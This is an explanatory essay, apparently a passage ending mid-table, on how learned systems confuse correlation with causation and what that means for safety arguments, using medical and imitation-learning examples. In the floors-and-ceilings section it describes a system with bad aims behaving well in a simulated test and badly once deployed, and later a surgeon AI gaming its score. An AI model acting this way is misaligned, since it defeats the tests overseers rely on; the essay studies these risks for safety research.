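# Causal understanding and safety arguments about learned systems

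## Correlation, causation and what a safety argument claims

Learned systems, such as language models and recommendation engines, get their behaviour from training on data or reward rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Much of what they learn is correlation, meaning which things tend to occur together. Choosing an action well often requires knowing what it would cause, and correlations can be a poor guide to that. A system with the right goals can therefore still do harm if it mistakes a correlation for a cause. Anyone who argues that a system is safe to use must assume something, explicitly or not, about how well it distinguishes correlation from causation.

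### Observing and intervening

A storm often follows a drop in a barometer's needle because low air pressure causes both. A person can therefore forecast the weather by watching the needle, but pushing the needle down would not cause a storm.

The forecaster needs P(Y|X), the probability of Y given that one has observed X. Someone who sets the barometer needle by hand needs P(Y|do(X)), the probability of Y given that somebody has set X from outside. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention, and the do notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(storm | needle low) is high, but P(storm | do(needle low)) is the ordinary rate of storms. Air pressure is a confounder here, a variable that makes the needle and storms correlate by influencing both. Woodward (2007) uses this contrast to define cause, so that X causes Y if there is a possible intervention on X under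 which X and Y would be correlated.

The words "from outside" are important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* imagines an experimenter who sets the dial by hand but chooses each setting to match the air pressure. The dial then still predicts storms. To remove the correlation, the experimenter has to set the dial independently of the pressure, for instance by using a randomising device. A drug trial can go wrong in another way. If giving patients a useless drug has a placebo effect, those who take it recover more often because the experimenter's act affects them by a route other than the drug itself. This matters for learned systems because their training data often record the actions of doctors, drivers or investors, who usually chose those actions in response to conditions that also affected the outcome.

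A causal graph is a drawing of such relations, with one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The barometer's graph has an arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm. The missing arrow from needle to storm is as much a part of the content as the two that are there. A full causal model adds how strong each influence is. In the usual mathematical form, the probability of everything together is a product with one factor per variable,

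P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ),

and an intervention on one variable replaces that variable's factor and leaves all the others alone. On the drawing, this amounts to deleting the arrows that point into the variable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a numerical example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days and never notices it. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On all other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on migraines. She values a banana at +1 and a migraine at −20. She eats a banana on 26% of days, and about 69% of those are deficiency days (0.18 out of 0.26), so if she kept a diary, it would show far more migraines on days with a banana than on days without one.

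| | Migraine, as observed | Expected value | Migraine, under do | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.65 | −12 | 0.26 | −4.2 |
| No banana | 0.12 | −2.4 | 0.26 | −5.2 |

If Cheryl decides by the observed frequencies, she will give up bananas. She will then lose one unit of value for every banana she would have eaten and have as many migraines as before.

Cheryl's diary would be enough to show whether bananas affect her migraines if it also recorded her potassium level. On days when she is deficient, the migraine rate is 0.9 with or without a banana, and on other days it is 0.1 either way, so comparing days within each group shows that the banana has no effect. Pearl's back-door criterion gives a general condition under which such comparisons identify the effect of an intervention. Unrecorded confounders can make these comparisons misleading. Cheryl could also avoid the need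 for a blood test by choosing her breakfast by coin flip. Her potassium level would then no longer affect whether she eats a banana, and the correlation would disappear from her new records.

A distribution shift is a change between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which people use it. If someone carries a barometer up to a mountain hut, where the air pressure is always lower, the rule "needle below this mark, storm coming" will raise the alarm nearly every day, even though nobody has touched the needle. Hobbhahn and Seiler, in *Causality, Transformative AI and alignment* (2022), argue that causal knowledge makes such changes easier to adapt to, since a change in the world usually alters a few mechanisms and leaves the rest as they were. In a blackout, a person who knows that a switch works a lamp by way of an electric current needs to learn only that the current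 is off. A store of correlations between switches and lamps doesn't show which of them no longer hold. A system can also cause a distribution shift by starting to act, because it then sets variables that it had previously only seen other people set.

### Trying and succeeding

Christiano, in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), calls a system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, and adds that, like a human, it "may or may not succeed". He compares it to a human assistant who tries their hardest. An assistant who buys apples because they wrongly believe their employer wants apples has made a mistake but is still aligned by this definition. Other writers use the word more broadly and count a good outcome as part of it. The narrow sense is more useful here because it separates what a system is trying to do from whether it is competent enough to succeed.

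Suppose Cheryl gives her diary to an adviser that shares her aims exactly, including how she weighs bananas against migraines, but infers effects from correlations. It will tell her to stop eating bananas. Its aims are already right, so changing them would not improve the advice. The error is in its prediction of what giving up bananas will do. A guarantee about a system's aims covers how it ranks outcomes, but not whether it correctly predicts which outcome each action will produce.

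Cheryl's mistake does little harm, but good intentions don't keep mistakes small. The harm depends on what the action does, and a capable system can carry out an elaborate plan just as efficiently on a wrong premise as on a right one. A well-meaning system would often check with people before doing anything drastic, but this helps only if the system or the people it asks can see that the step is drastic, which requires knowing something about its effects.

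### What counts as causal understanding

Causal understanding here means the ability to predict the effects of interventions correctly, including interventions that did not occur in training, whatever form that ability takes internally. Hobbhahn and Seiler likewise write that the representation need not be explicit and could sit in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. A system that contains a causal graph with wrong arrows fails this definition, as does one that has memorised the results of every intervention it has tried but cannot predict the results of new ones.

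The technical literature offers some support for defining causal understanding by performance. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines an AI agent's subjective causal model as the structural causal model (a set of equations that give each variable's value from its direct causes) that describes the policies the agent chooses in different scenarios. Under this definition, the model is whatever set of causal beliefs fits the agent's choices, and nobody has to find it represented inside the machine. Because the model is subjective, an agent can act consistently on one that is false. Causal understanding therefore also requires that the model agree with the world, at least for the interventions at stake.

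Understanding in this sense varies by degree and by subject. A system may predict the effects of drugs well but those of price changes very poorly, and it may be right about small doses and wrong about large ones. Asking whether it understands causation is therefore too coarse to settle anything, and one has to ask about particular variables and how far the conditions of use will differ from those in training. The Causal Incentives Working Group, researchers who apply causal models to AI, summarises a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt as showing that robust generalisation under distribution shift requires a causal model. How much the theorem establishes depends on its assumptions about the range of shifts.

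### Floors and ceilings

A safety argument is a chain of premises meant to show that a system will not cause serious harm in a stated use. Developers and regulators need such arguments because they have to decide what makes a system safe enough to deploy and what would be sufficient evidence of that. The introduction to *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* (Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, 2023) poses both questions. Some premises concern the system's surroundings, for example that an operator can switch it off. Others concern what the system can do, and these come in two forms.

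A floor premise holds that the system can do at least a certain thing. For example, one proposal is to make systems safe by having them avoid plans with large side effects. Manheim, in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), objects that a system estimates a plan's side effects with the same causal model it uses to choose the plan. If the model leaves out a side effect, the penalty for side effects leaves it out too. The proposal therefore depends on a floor premise that the system can foresee at least those effects that would do serious harm.

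A ceiling premise holds that the system cannot do a certain thing. Suppose a developer places a system in a simulated office, sees it behave well, and infers that it will behave well in a real one. A system with bad aims could behave well in the simulation and badly in the real office if it worked out that its actions have lasting consequences only in the real one. Without independent grounds to trust the system's aims, the developer is relying on the ceiling premise that the system cannot detect this causal difference.

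A successful demonstration supports the claim that a system has at least a certain level of ability (a floor), but only under similar conditions, and a distribution shift can make that claim false. A single success is enough to refute the claim that a system's ability stays below a certain level (a ceiling), while a long run of failures may only mean that the testers tested it poorly. Ceilings also tend to become outdated because developers keep training their systems to be more capable.

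The two forms can also conflict. A system that can foresee how its actions will affect the people around it has much of what it needs to foresee how they will affect its overseer, the person or process that judges, rewards or stops it. A developer who assumes the first ability and denies the second needs to explain why the system would have one without the other. Training might leave one out, since a system can understand some subjects and not others, as noted above, but that is a further premise and needs its own evidence.

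Three questions follow. Can a system that tries to do what people want produce good outcomes without causal understanding? How can a system act safely on correlations, and when does that stop being possible? What minimum or maximum ability to detect causal structure do existing safety arguments assume, and do theorems and experiments support that assumption? The answer to the first question is sometimes yes, because a correlation can be enough to justify caution. In Hobbhahn and Seiler's example, a person who hears an alarm has reason to be careful without knowing what set it off, but has to know whether the cause was a fire or an earthquake to choose what to do next.

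### How the question entered alignment writing

Causal questions entered this discussion partly through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguished several ways in which optimising for a metric goes wrong. In the causal variant, somebody acts on the measure and so changes its relation to the goal. Manheim argued in a post the same year that this variant is harder to avoid through caution than those that come from over-optimisation alone. A later post, *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, treated all the variants as mistaken beliefs about the causal diagram.

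Hobbhahn and Seiler treated causal models as a capability. They argued that transformative AI will plausibly have causal models of the world, because such models are compact and guide action. To illustrate compactness, they used twenty yes-or-no variables. A table of every combination has over a million free entries, but if the variables fall into four independent groups of five, 124 numbers are enough. The reduction depends on the variables actually being independent in this way, and the arithmetic does not show that a trained network would find the groups. They offered no experiments and called their view a hunch. Much of their post lists open questions, including whether GPT-3, a language model of the time, had a causal model at all, and whether systems trained by reward learn causes automatically because they intervene. Unlike most of this literature, they also worried that a model might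 see causes where there are none. People do this, as in the many single-cause stories told after any election, and a model trained on human text might pick up the habit.

Later in 2022, Kirk and Krueger raised the possibility that networks trained on fixed datasets would keep relying on correlates as if they were causes, even as the networks grew larger. The 2023 introduction by Everitt and colleagues added that harm, manipulation, deception and intention are themselves causal concepts, so specifying precisely what a safe system must not do involves talking about causes.

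*Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety* (Bellot, 2025) collects twelve such arguments. Only a few concern what the system itself must know. One of these is about whether an AI system could ever learn to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run, and Bellot treats the answer as a definite yes or no that depends on the data and the assumptions. Most of the others are about how people could use causal methods to infer a system's beliefs from its behaviour, bound what it will do in unfamiliar conditions, design better evaluations, or get a second opinion on a plan. A second opinion could help because finding the best plan may be very hard, while estimating the effects of a proposed plan is more tractable and well studied. An overseer might therefore catch a system's causal mistake without being able to plan as well as the system does, but would still need data and causal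 assumptions good enough for the estimate. Bellot wrote the list to make the case for causality research, and several entries are hopes for methods that researchers have yet to develop.

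## How an aligned system does harm by acting on correlations

Cheryl's mistake about bananas is more serious when the decision is whether to treat a patient. The system in the following example tries to maximize the number of patients who recover, which is exactly what the hospital wants.

### From records to a harmful rule

A hospital gives a learned system its past records and lets it decide who should get a certain treatment. Half of the patients are severe cases and half are mild. The doctors could tell which were which, and they treated 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The treatment helps both groups by the same amount, raising the chance of recovery from 30% to 50% in severe cases and from 70% to 90% in mild ones. The records list who got the treatment and who recovered, but the doctors never wrote down severity. For 1,000 past patients the full picture is this:

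| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

The system is given only the last row. It learns that 58% of treated patients recover and 62% of untreated ones. Both figures are correct, and testing them on records the hospital had set aside will confirm them. The system picks the action with the higher recovery rate, so it withholds the treatment from everyone. Of the next 1,000 patients, 500 recover (150 severe cases and 350 mild), compared with 600 under the doctors. If the system had treated everyone, 700 would have recovered (250 severe and 450 mild).

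The error comes in at the choice of action. The system compared P(recovery | treated) with P(recovery | untreated), when it needed to know what would happen if it set the treatment itself:

P(recovery | treated) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

The two lines use the same recovery rates but different weights. The first uses the mix of patients the doctors chose to treat, four-fifths of whom were severe cases, and the second uses the mix of all patients who arrive. Without treatment, switching to the mix of all patients lowers the overall recovery rate from 62% to 50%.

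If nobody had been treated, 38% of the patients the doctors chose to treat would have recovered, compared with 62% of the others. The treatment closed 20 points of that 24-point gap, and the remaining 4 appear in the records as if the treatment had done harm. A larger dataset would only make the estimate of those 4 points more precise. The better the doctors are at picking out the sickest patients for treatment, the worse the treatment looks. The records would show the full 20-point benefit if the doctors had treated patients by coin flip, and no difference if they had treated 75% of severe cases and 25% of mild ones.

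If the records also include a column for severity, the system finds that 50% of severe cases recover with treatment and 30% without, while 90% of mild cases recover with treatment and 70% without. With the same aims and decision rule as before, it now treats everyone, and 70% recover. This works only because the doctors treated some patients and left others untreated in each group. If they had treated every severe case, the records would contain no untreated severe patients to compare with.

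A rough record of severity removes only part of the error. Suppose a nurse recorded each patient's condition as severe or mild and was right nine times out of ten, whether or not the patient later got the treatment. If the system compared patients with the same record, it would find a benefit of about 9 points, less than half of the true benefit. If the nurse was right three times out of four, the apparent benefit would be about 0.2 points, and most datasets couldn't distinguish that from zero.

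### The pneumonia model

Something close to this happened in the 1990s, although researchers caught the problem before it affected any patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project at several institutions that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen patient who survives, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

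The project also tried a less accurate method that produces readable rules. One rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds, in slides for a talk, that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A model that had learned this pattern could have kept asthmatic patients out of hospital, even though their low risk depended on being treated there.

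The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also got more aggressive care, and so the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but anyone could see the coefficient responsible and change it by hand.

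Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model again rated asthma as a sign of lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care, but they did not confirm this.

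The asthma rule looked wrong to people because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Nothing in the records marked the rule as an error, and the records don't contain the correct weight for asthma either. Setting the weight to zero would rate these patients as average, when their risk without hospital care is much higher than average. A readable model helps a reviewer who has the causal knowledge the model lacks, but it helps less with a pattern that nobody finds odd.

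### Accurate predictions and harmful decisions

In the treatment example, the hospital would at least get a warning, because the system predicted 62% recovery and only 50% of patients recovered. But a model's predictions can also appear to improve while decisions based on them do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) shows when this happens.

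The main example is a cancer centre that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to keep the therapy for those with the best chance of surviving another six months, and trains a model to predict survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now treating only the patients who don't benefit from it.

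A hypothetical example shows how this affects the model's score. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of these patients survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without. When the centre starts using the model, overall survival drops from 50% to 40%. But the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients whom the model ranked lower now die more often, so its ranking better separates survivors from those who die. Anyone who judged the model by its AUC would conclude that it had improved.

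The proof assumes that the treatment, the outcome and the patient feature each take two values. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, which means one group is treated and the other is not. The mix of patients stays the same. If the policy is to treat patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment hurts neither group, the AUC cannot fall. The model does harm exactly when the new policy takes the treatment away from a group that benefited from it or gives it to a group that it hurts. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the model was on the old records.

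Under these conditions, a change in the AUC can mean opposite things, depending on what doctors did before:

| New policy | Doctors used to treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those with a good predicted outcome | everyone | harm | benefit |
| Treat those with a good predicted outcome | no one | benefit | harm |
| Treat those at high risk | everyone | benefit | harm |
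| Treat those at high risk | no one | harm | benefit |

A hospital could therefore also make the reverse mistake and withdraw a model that was helping, because its AUC had gone down.

A second theorem concerns calibration. If a model is calibrated, then about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive, and likewise for other predictions. If a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after doctors begin to use it, then either doctors treat the same patients as before or the treatment has no effect on those for whom the decision changed. A model that helps patients by changing their treatment must therefore lose its calibration. In the radiotherapy example, a check would show that the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance and only 20% survived. That is informative, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that other things at the hospital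 may also have changed. The usual response is to update the model on new data, but here that would not undo the harm. The updated model would correctly predict 20% for these patients, and the centre would go on withholding the therapy from them.

These results come from theorems and simulations, with no patient data. The simulations produced harmful models with a rising AUC under treatment effects of ordinary size, and also when a treatment helped some patients and hurt others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to future work the case in which doctors already treated some patients and not others, so their theorems do not cover the treatment example above. It is unknown how often hospitals do harm this way, but doctors do use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*,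 discuss patients in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support for that reason. The patient then dies, so the prediction comes true even if the patient would have done well on life support.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises the worry that a system that learns from the results of its own decisions will repeat this loop on a larger scale. It proposes, as one partial remedy, giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from and requires knowing which outcomes were influenced.

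To test whether using a model helps, Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. A developer cannot get the same evidence from stored records. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that held-out records can be used to check a prediction, but not to check a decision rule directly, because nobody knows how a patient would have done under the treatment they did not get. Developers often fill that gap with their own model's estimates, which biases the result in favour of the new rule.

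Trials are slow, however, and developers update models often. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, consider it infeasible to run a trial for each update and propose using an old trial to bound how much good or harm a new model could do. Their method assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. They say that this assumption can fail, for instance if doctors act against the prediction, and that trial data can refute it but never confirm it. They designed the method mainly for diagnoses, where the prediction does not change the right answer. A survival forecast can change it, because the decision it informs affects whether the patient survives.

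Another option is to train models to predict what will happen under each possible treatment. This addresses the problem directly, but it requires either large randomised trials or records that include every confounder. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) builds such a model from published estimates of treatment effects and reports that the model's accuracy depends on how good those estimates are and whether they apply to the patients in question.

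### When the action breaks the link

In all of these cases somebody used one thing as a sign of another and then acted in a way that changed how the two were related. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart. They describe a regulator (whoever is doing the steering) who has a goal but can only observe a proxy for it. In causal Goodhart the regulator intervenes, and the intervention weakens or removes the relationship between proxy and goal. This differs from merely selecting among existing cases, such as admitting only students who score above a cutoff. Their simple example of causal Goodhart is a planner who chooses sites for windmills using a model of wind speeds. If the planner puts enough windmills in one area, they slow the wind, and the model no longer applies there.

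The regulator can intervene at different points in the causal graph. A teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills acts on a shared cause of their scores on two tests. The scores may well rise, but each test will then probably be a poorer guide to the other, because students now differ little in skills that affect both scores. The regulator can also act on a variable between the goal and the proxy, which may raise the proxy and do nothing for the goal. Or the regulator can set the proxy directly, as a teacher does by changing the grades, or as someone does by pushing down the barometer needle.

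The same is partly true of the hospital system's decision. In the old records, untreated patients tended to have mild cases and so were likely to recover. When the system withholds treatment from everyone, no one's case becomes milder. Being untreated no longer indicates how severe a case is, and only the direct effect of going without treatment remains, which is bad.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that causal Goodhart does not require an incorrect understanding of the relationships, whereas Manheim's post of the same year says it is always a mistake of understanding. The example of the windmill planner suggests how both can be right. The planner may know precisely how wind varies across the region now and still fail to consider how the windmills will change the wind. A developer who wants to rule out this kind of failure therefore has to show that the system predicts the effects of its own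 actions as well as the undisturbed world.

### Whether caution helps

Manheim claims that caution helps less against causal mistakes than against over-optimisation. Suppose a drug helps at moderate doses and harms at high ones, and a system has data only on moderate doses. If the system raises the dose slowly and has someone outside check the results, it can get most of the benefit and stop before the harm. Manheim recommends such precautions, including limiting how hard a system optimises and letting people revise the measure it uses. A causal mistake, by contrast, can do damage as soon as a system is free to act without restriction in a complicated world. His example is a campaign to protect crops by removing the birds that eat them, when the birds also eat other pests.

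The treatment example supports him up to a point. Suppose the hospital lets the system decide for only a randomly chosen tenth of the patients. Overall recovery then falls from 60% to 59%. The harm is ten times smaller, but the policy does no good even at this scale. The hospital can learn from comparing that tenth with the rest, and a system can sometimes correct its causal errors by this kind of trial and error. But Manheim warns that harmful effects may show up only after long delays, in which case even a careful comparison would come too late to protect some people.

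Manheim also argues that greater intelligence will not solve the problem, because working out causal structure is computationally hard and requires a lot of data. Even with randomised trials, he writes, one would have to test every combination of factors, and ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. This is a fair point about learning a whole causal structure, but a single decision often requires knowing much less. A trial that assigned the hospital's treatment by coin flip would show the average benefit of 20 points without anyone measuring severity. When a commenter asked in what sense the problem was computationally hard, Manheim pointed to a paper and said that computational complexity was not his area.

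Manheim expects these failures to appear when developers deploy systems widely rather than in earlier tests, because people currently use their own causal understanding to choose a system's options. This offers limited protection, since in both medical examples people had picked the options, and each was a normal thing for a doctor to do.

The main reply in the comments was that a good decision-maker would know about causal Goodhart and act conservatively where the risk of it is high. On this view the problem needs no separate solution, because any adequate theory of decision-making, or careful human deliberation about what the system should do, would cover it. Manheim doubted that existing research agendas covered it, but allowed that a system might avoid the problem by identifying areas where it does not understand the causes and being extra careful there.

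The hospital's numbers show how the reply could work. Let the system consider two hypotheses. On the first, the records can be taken at face value, and treatment lowers the chance of recovery by 4 points. On the second, doctors treated the sicker patients, and treatment raises it by 20 points. If q is the probability the system gives to the second hypothesis, treating is the better choice when

20q > 4(1 − q), that is, when q > 1/6.

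The system only needs to give the truth a chance of more than one in six. A simpler kind of caution, doing what the doctors did until it knew more, would also have helped. It would have kept recovery at 60%, though imitation has errors of its own.

But a system that has never considered why some patients got the treatment gives the second hypothesis no weight. It then estimates, from plenty of data, a small but clear advantage in withholding treatment, and has no reason to be careful. If doctors instead gave a scarce treatment to the patients most likely to recover, a useless treatment would look good. To weigh these two possibilities, the system has to know something about how doctors choose whom to treat. The reply in the comments is therefore right that full causal knowledge is unnecessary, but it assumes that the system can tell where its causal knowledge might be wrong.

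### What good intentions can repair

In *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, Armstrong (2020) imagines being an AI that sincerely wants to do what its makers intended, and asks which problems those good intentions would solve. He describes himself in this role as "well-intentioned, but not well-informed".

In Armstrong's example, an AI has been trained to go through a maze to a red door, the only red object there. It is then put in a maze where the only door is blue and the only red object is a window. Its makers may have wanted it to reach doors or to reach red objects, and the training fits both. A system that acted only on the more likely reading would ignore the other. Armstrong's AI goes to both the door and the window, and chooses the order by how far away they are and how probable each reading is. Its makers may also have wanted it to stay at the right place, so if the episode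 continues after both visits, it waits wherever it thinks they more likely wanted it to stay. If it can ask for clarification, it does, and it will accept some loss to get an answer.

Good intentions help because they give the AI a reason to keep several readings of its task in mind and to welcome correction. Armstrong concludes that, under certain conditions, we need not worry unduly about Goodhart effects in such a system. The system must weigh all the candidate goals by their probability, instead of choosing only the most likely one, and put them on a common scale. The true goal must be among the candidates, and its assigned probability must not be unfairly low. If achieving more of something matters less and less, the learning process must account for that.

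In the maze, the AI is uncertain only about what its makers want. It already knows that walking towards the door will bring it to the door. In the hospital, the system knows that it should help patients recover, but not what effects its actions will have. Asking the doctors whether they want patients to recover would teach it nothing. It would be more useful to ask why some patients got the treatment and others did not, but the system only has reason to ask this if it suspects that the answer matters. Armstrong's method still works if the system applies it to causes, as in the calculation with q above, where it weighs two accounts of the records instead of two goals. But the true account must still be among the candidates, and wanting to help does not ensure that it is.

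Armstrong also imagines the AI as a surgeon whose score depends on how few cancer cells remain in the patient. A laser would score better than a human surgeon's scalpel, and dissolving the patient in acid would score better still. To rule out the acid, the AI tries to preserve everything that accompanied successful operations in the past. Successful patients survived for years, thanked the surgeon and paid more taxes. They were also more likely to develop dementia, because they lived longer. Preserving these features rules out the acid, because it would kill the patient. But the AI would also prod its patients to thank it and file their tax returns, and would keep their risk of dementia from falling. Armstrong's remedy is to have people say which of these features they care about. The AI would then stop preserving the dementia risk, but it would still have to work out for itself what the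 laser does to a patient.

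## Predictors and imitators that are put in charge of actions

If the hospital's system had copied the doctors, it would not have withheld treatment from everyone. Copying is a common way to build a system that acts. A developer trains a model to predict what an expert will do next, and then carries out the predictions. Language models start out this way too. Training on human text teaches them to predict what people write, and their output becomes an action when somebody sends it to a customer or runs it as a program.

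An imitator that cannot see what the expert saw chooses less well. Less obviously, it also errs by drawing conclusions from its own choices as if the expert had made them.

### Taking one's own choice as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this mistake with an example of two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told.

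A model trained on these records correctly predicts that the expert will open each box with probability 1/2. Once the expert has opened one, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right. If the model chooses the box instead, it follows its own prediction and picks at random. It still predicts a prize with certainty, because a prize always followed in the records, but the true probability is now 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

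Let θ be the hidden fact (where the prize is), a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If the model treats its action as one more observation, its belief about θ becomes

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

If it treats the action as an intervention, the belief becomes

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take this action if the hidden fact θ were true. When the expert acts, the action is evidence about θ, because θ influenced the choice. When the model acts without knowing θ, its choice is equally likely whatever θ is, so the factor must be removed. On the causal graph, this means deleting the arrow from θ to the action. The model can still learn about θ from what happens after it acts.

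Those results can be too weak to correct the mistake. Suppose there are two slot machines, and the better one pays out on 70% of plays and the other on 30%. The expert knows which is better and plays it 95% of the time. The model starts by giving each machine an even chance of being the better one. Machine 2 is better, but the model happens to play machine 1 and loses, then plays it again and loses again. The table shows the probability the model gives to the false hypothesis that machine 1 is better.

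| | Own action as observation | Own action as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 50% | 50% |
| Plays machine 1 | 95% | 50% |
| Loses | 89% | 30% |
| Plays machine 1 again | 99.4% | 30% |
| Loses again | 98.5% | 16% |

In the left column, each play multiplies the odds in favour of machine 1 by 19 (0.95/0.05) and each loss multiplies them by only 3/7 (0.3/0.7), so the odds rise even when the model loses. After the first loss, the model chooses machine 1 again with a probability of about 85%, compared with 32% if it had treated its play as an intervention.

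Ortega and colleagues ran a similar game with five machines for twenty rounds. They show three runs in which the model treated its actions as observations, and in two of them it settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs in which it treated its actions as interventions, it tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end.

The correct update depends on the causal structure. If opening a box caused the prize to be in it, the model would be right to infer the prize's location from its own choice. A model that has only the probabilities of actions and observations cannot distinguish this case from one in which opening a box has no effect on where the prize is.

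In a conversation, the words a language model has already written are its actions, and the user's words are observations. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper. A person who names Maxwell as the author usually has a reason to think so. The model may therefore treat its own guess as evidence when it predicts the next words, and write about Maxwell's paper with more confidence than it had when it guessed. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the prompt gives a lot of information about the hidden facts, and large when the prompt is ambiguous and the model has no way to get more information.

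### What data the repair needs

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's action, then samples and takes an action of its own. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then says what they would have done at that point, and training raises the probability the model assigns to that answer. In the slot machine game, the model might play machine 1 while the expert says "machine 2". Over many games, the model's earlier plays help predict the expert's answers only through the wins and losses that followed, so the model learns to stop treating the plays themselves as evidence. Ordinary training on what happened is enough for predicting what the world will do.

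This requires an expert who is present during training, knows the hidden facts and can respond to situations that result from the model's actions. Recordings cannot replace the expert, because if the model picks a different action from the one in the recording, the rest of the recording no longer fits. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because the hidden facts may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues point out that this would remain true even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of events. Learning to act from recordings alone therefore requires assumptions about what the expert knew, and in 2021 they considered building such assumptions into training an open problem.

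In DAgger, an older method, an expert also labels situations that the imitator reaches. This addresses the distribution shift when an imitator drifts into situations the expert never visited. An imitator that predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from DAgger, but when some facts are hidden from the imitator, even a perfect predictor needs the expert's answers.

### When more information makes an imitator worse

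The imitator in the box example had too little information, but extra information can also make an imitator fail. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the one that sees the dashboard drives badly because it has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

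Training would favour such a rule because it matches the recorded driving so closely. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames out of every 200. A rule that repeats whatever the driver did in the previous frame is wrong only when the braking starts and when it stops, so it is right 99% of the time. A rule that detects pedestrians and is right 97% of the time scores lower on the recordings. But when the rule that repeats the previous action controls the car, it never brakes, because the car starts with its brake off and no human driver is there to press it.

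De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks, including driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper) and playing the Atari game Pong. They gave one group of imitators the previous action as extra information, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. The others saw either random noise in its place or the unmodified screen. All the imitators predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they had a lower prediction error on held-out demonstrations but also a lower score in the game.

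De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study by Wang and co-workers that show the same pattern. The study compared two policies in a realistic driving game, one that received the car's past path as input and one that did not.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error measure on held-out data | 0.834 | 0.989 |
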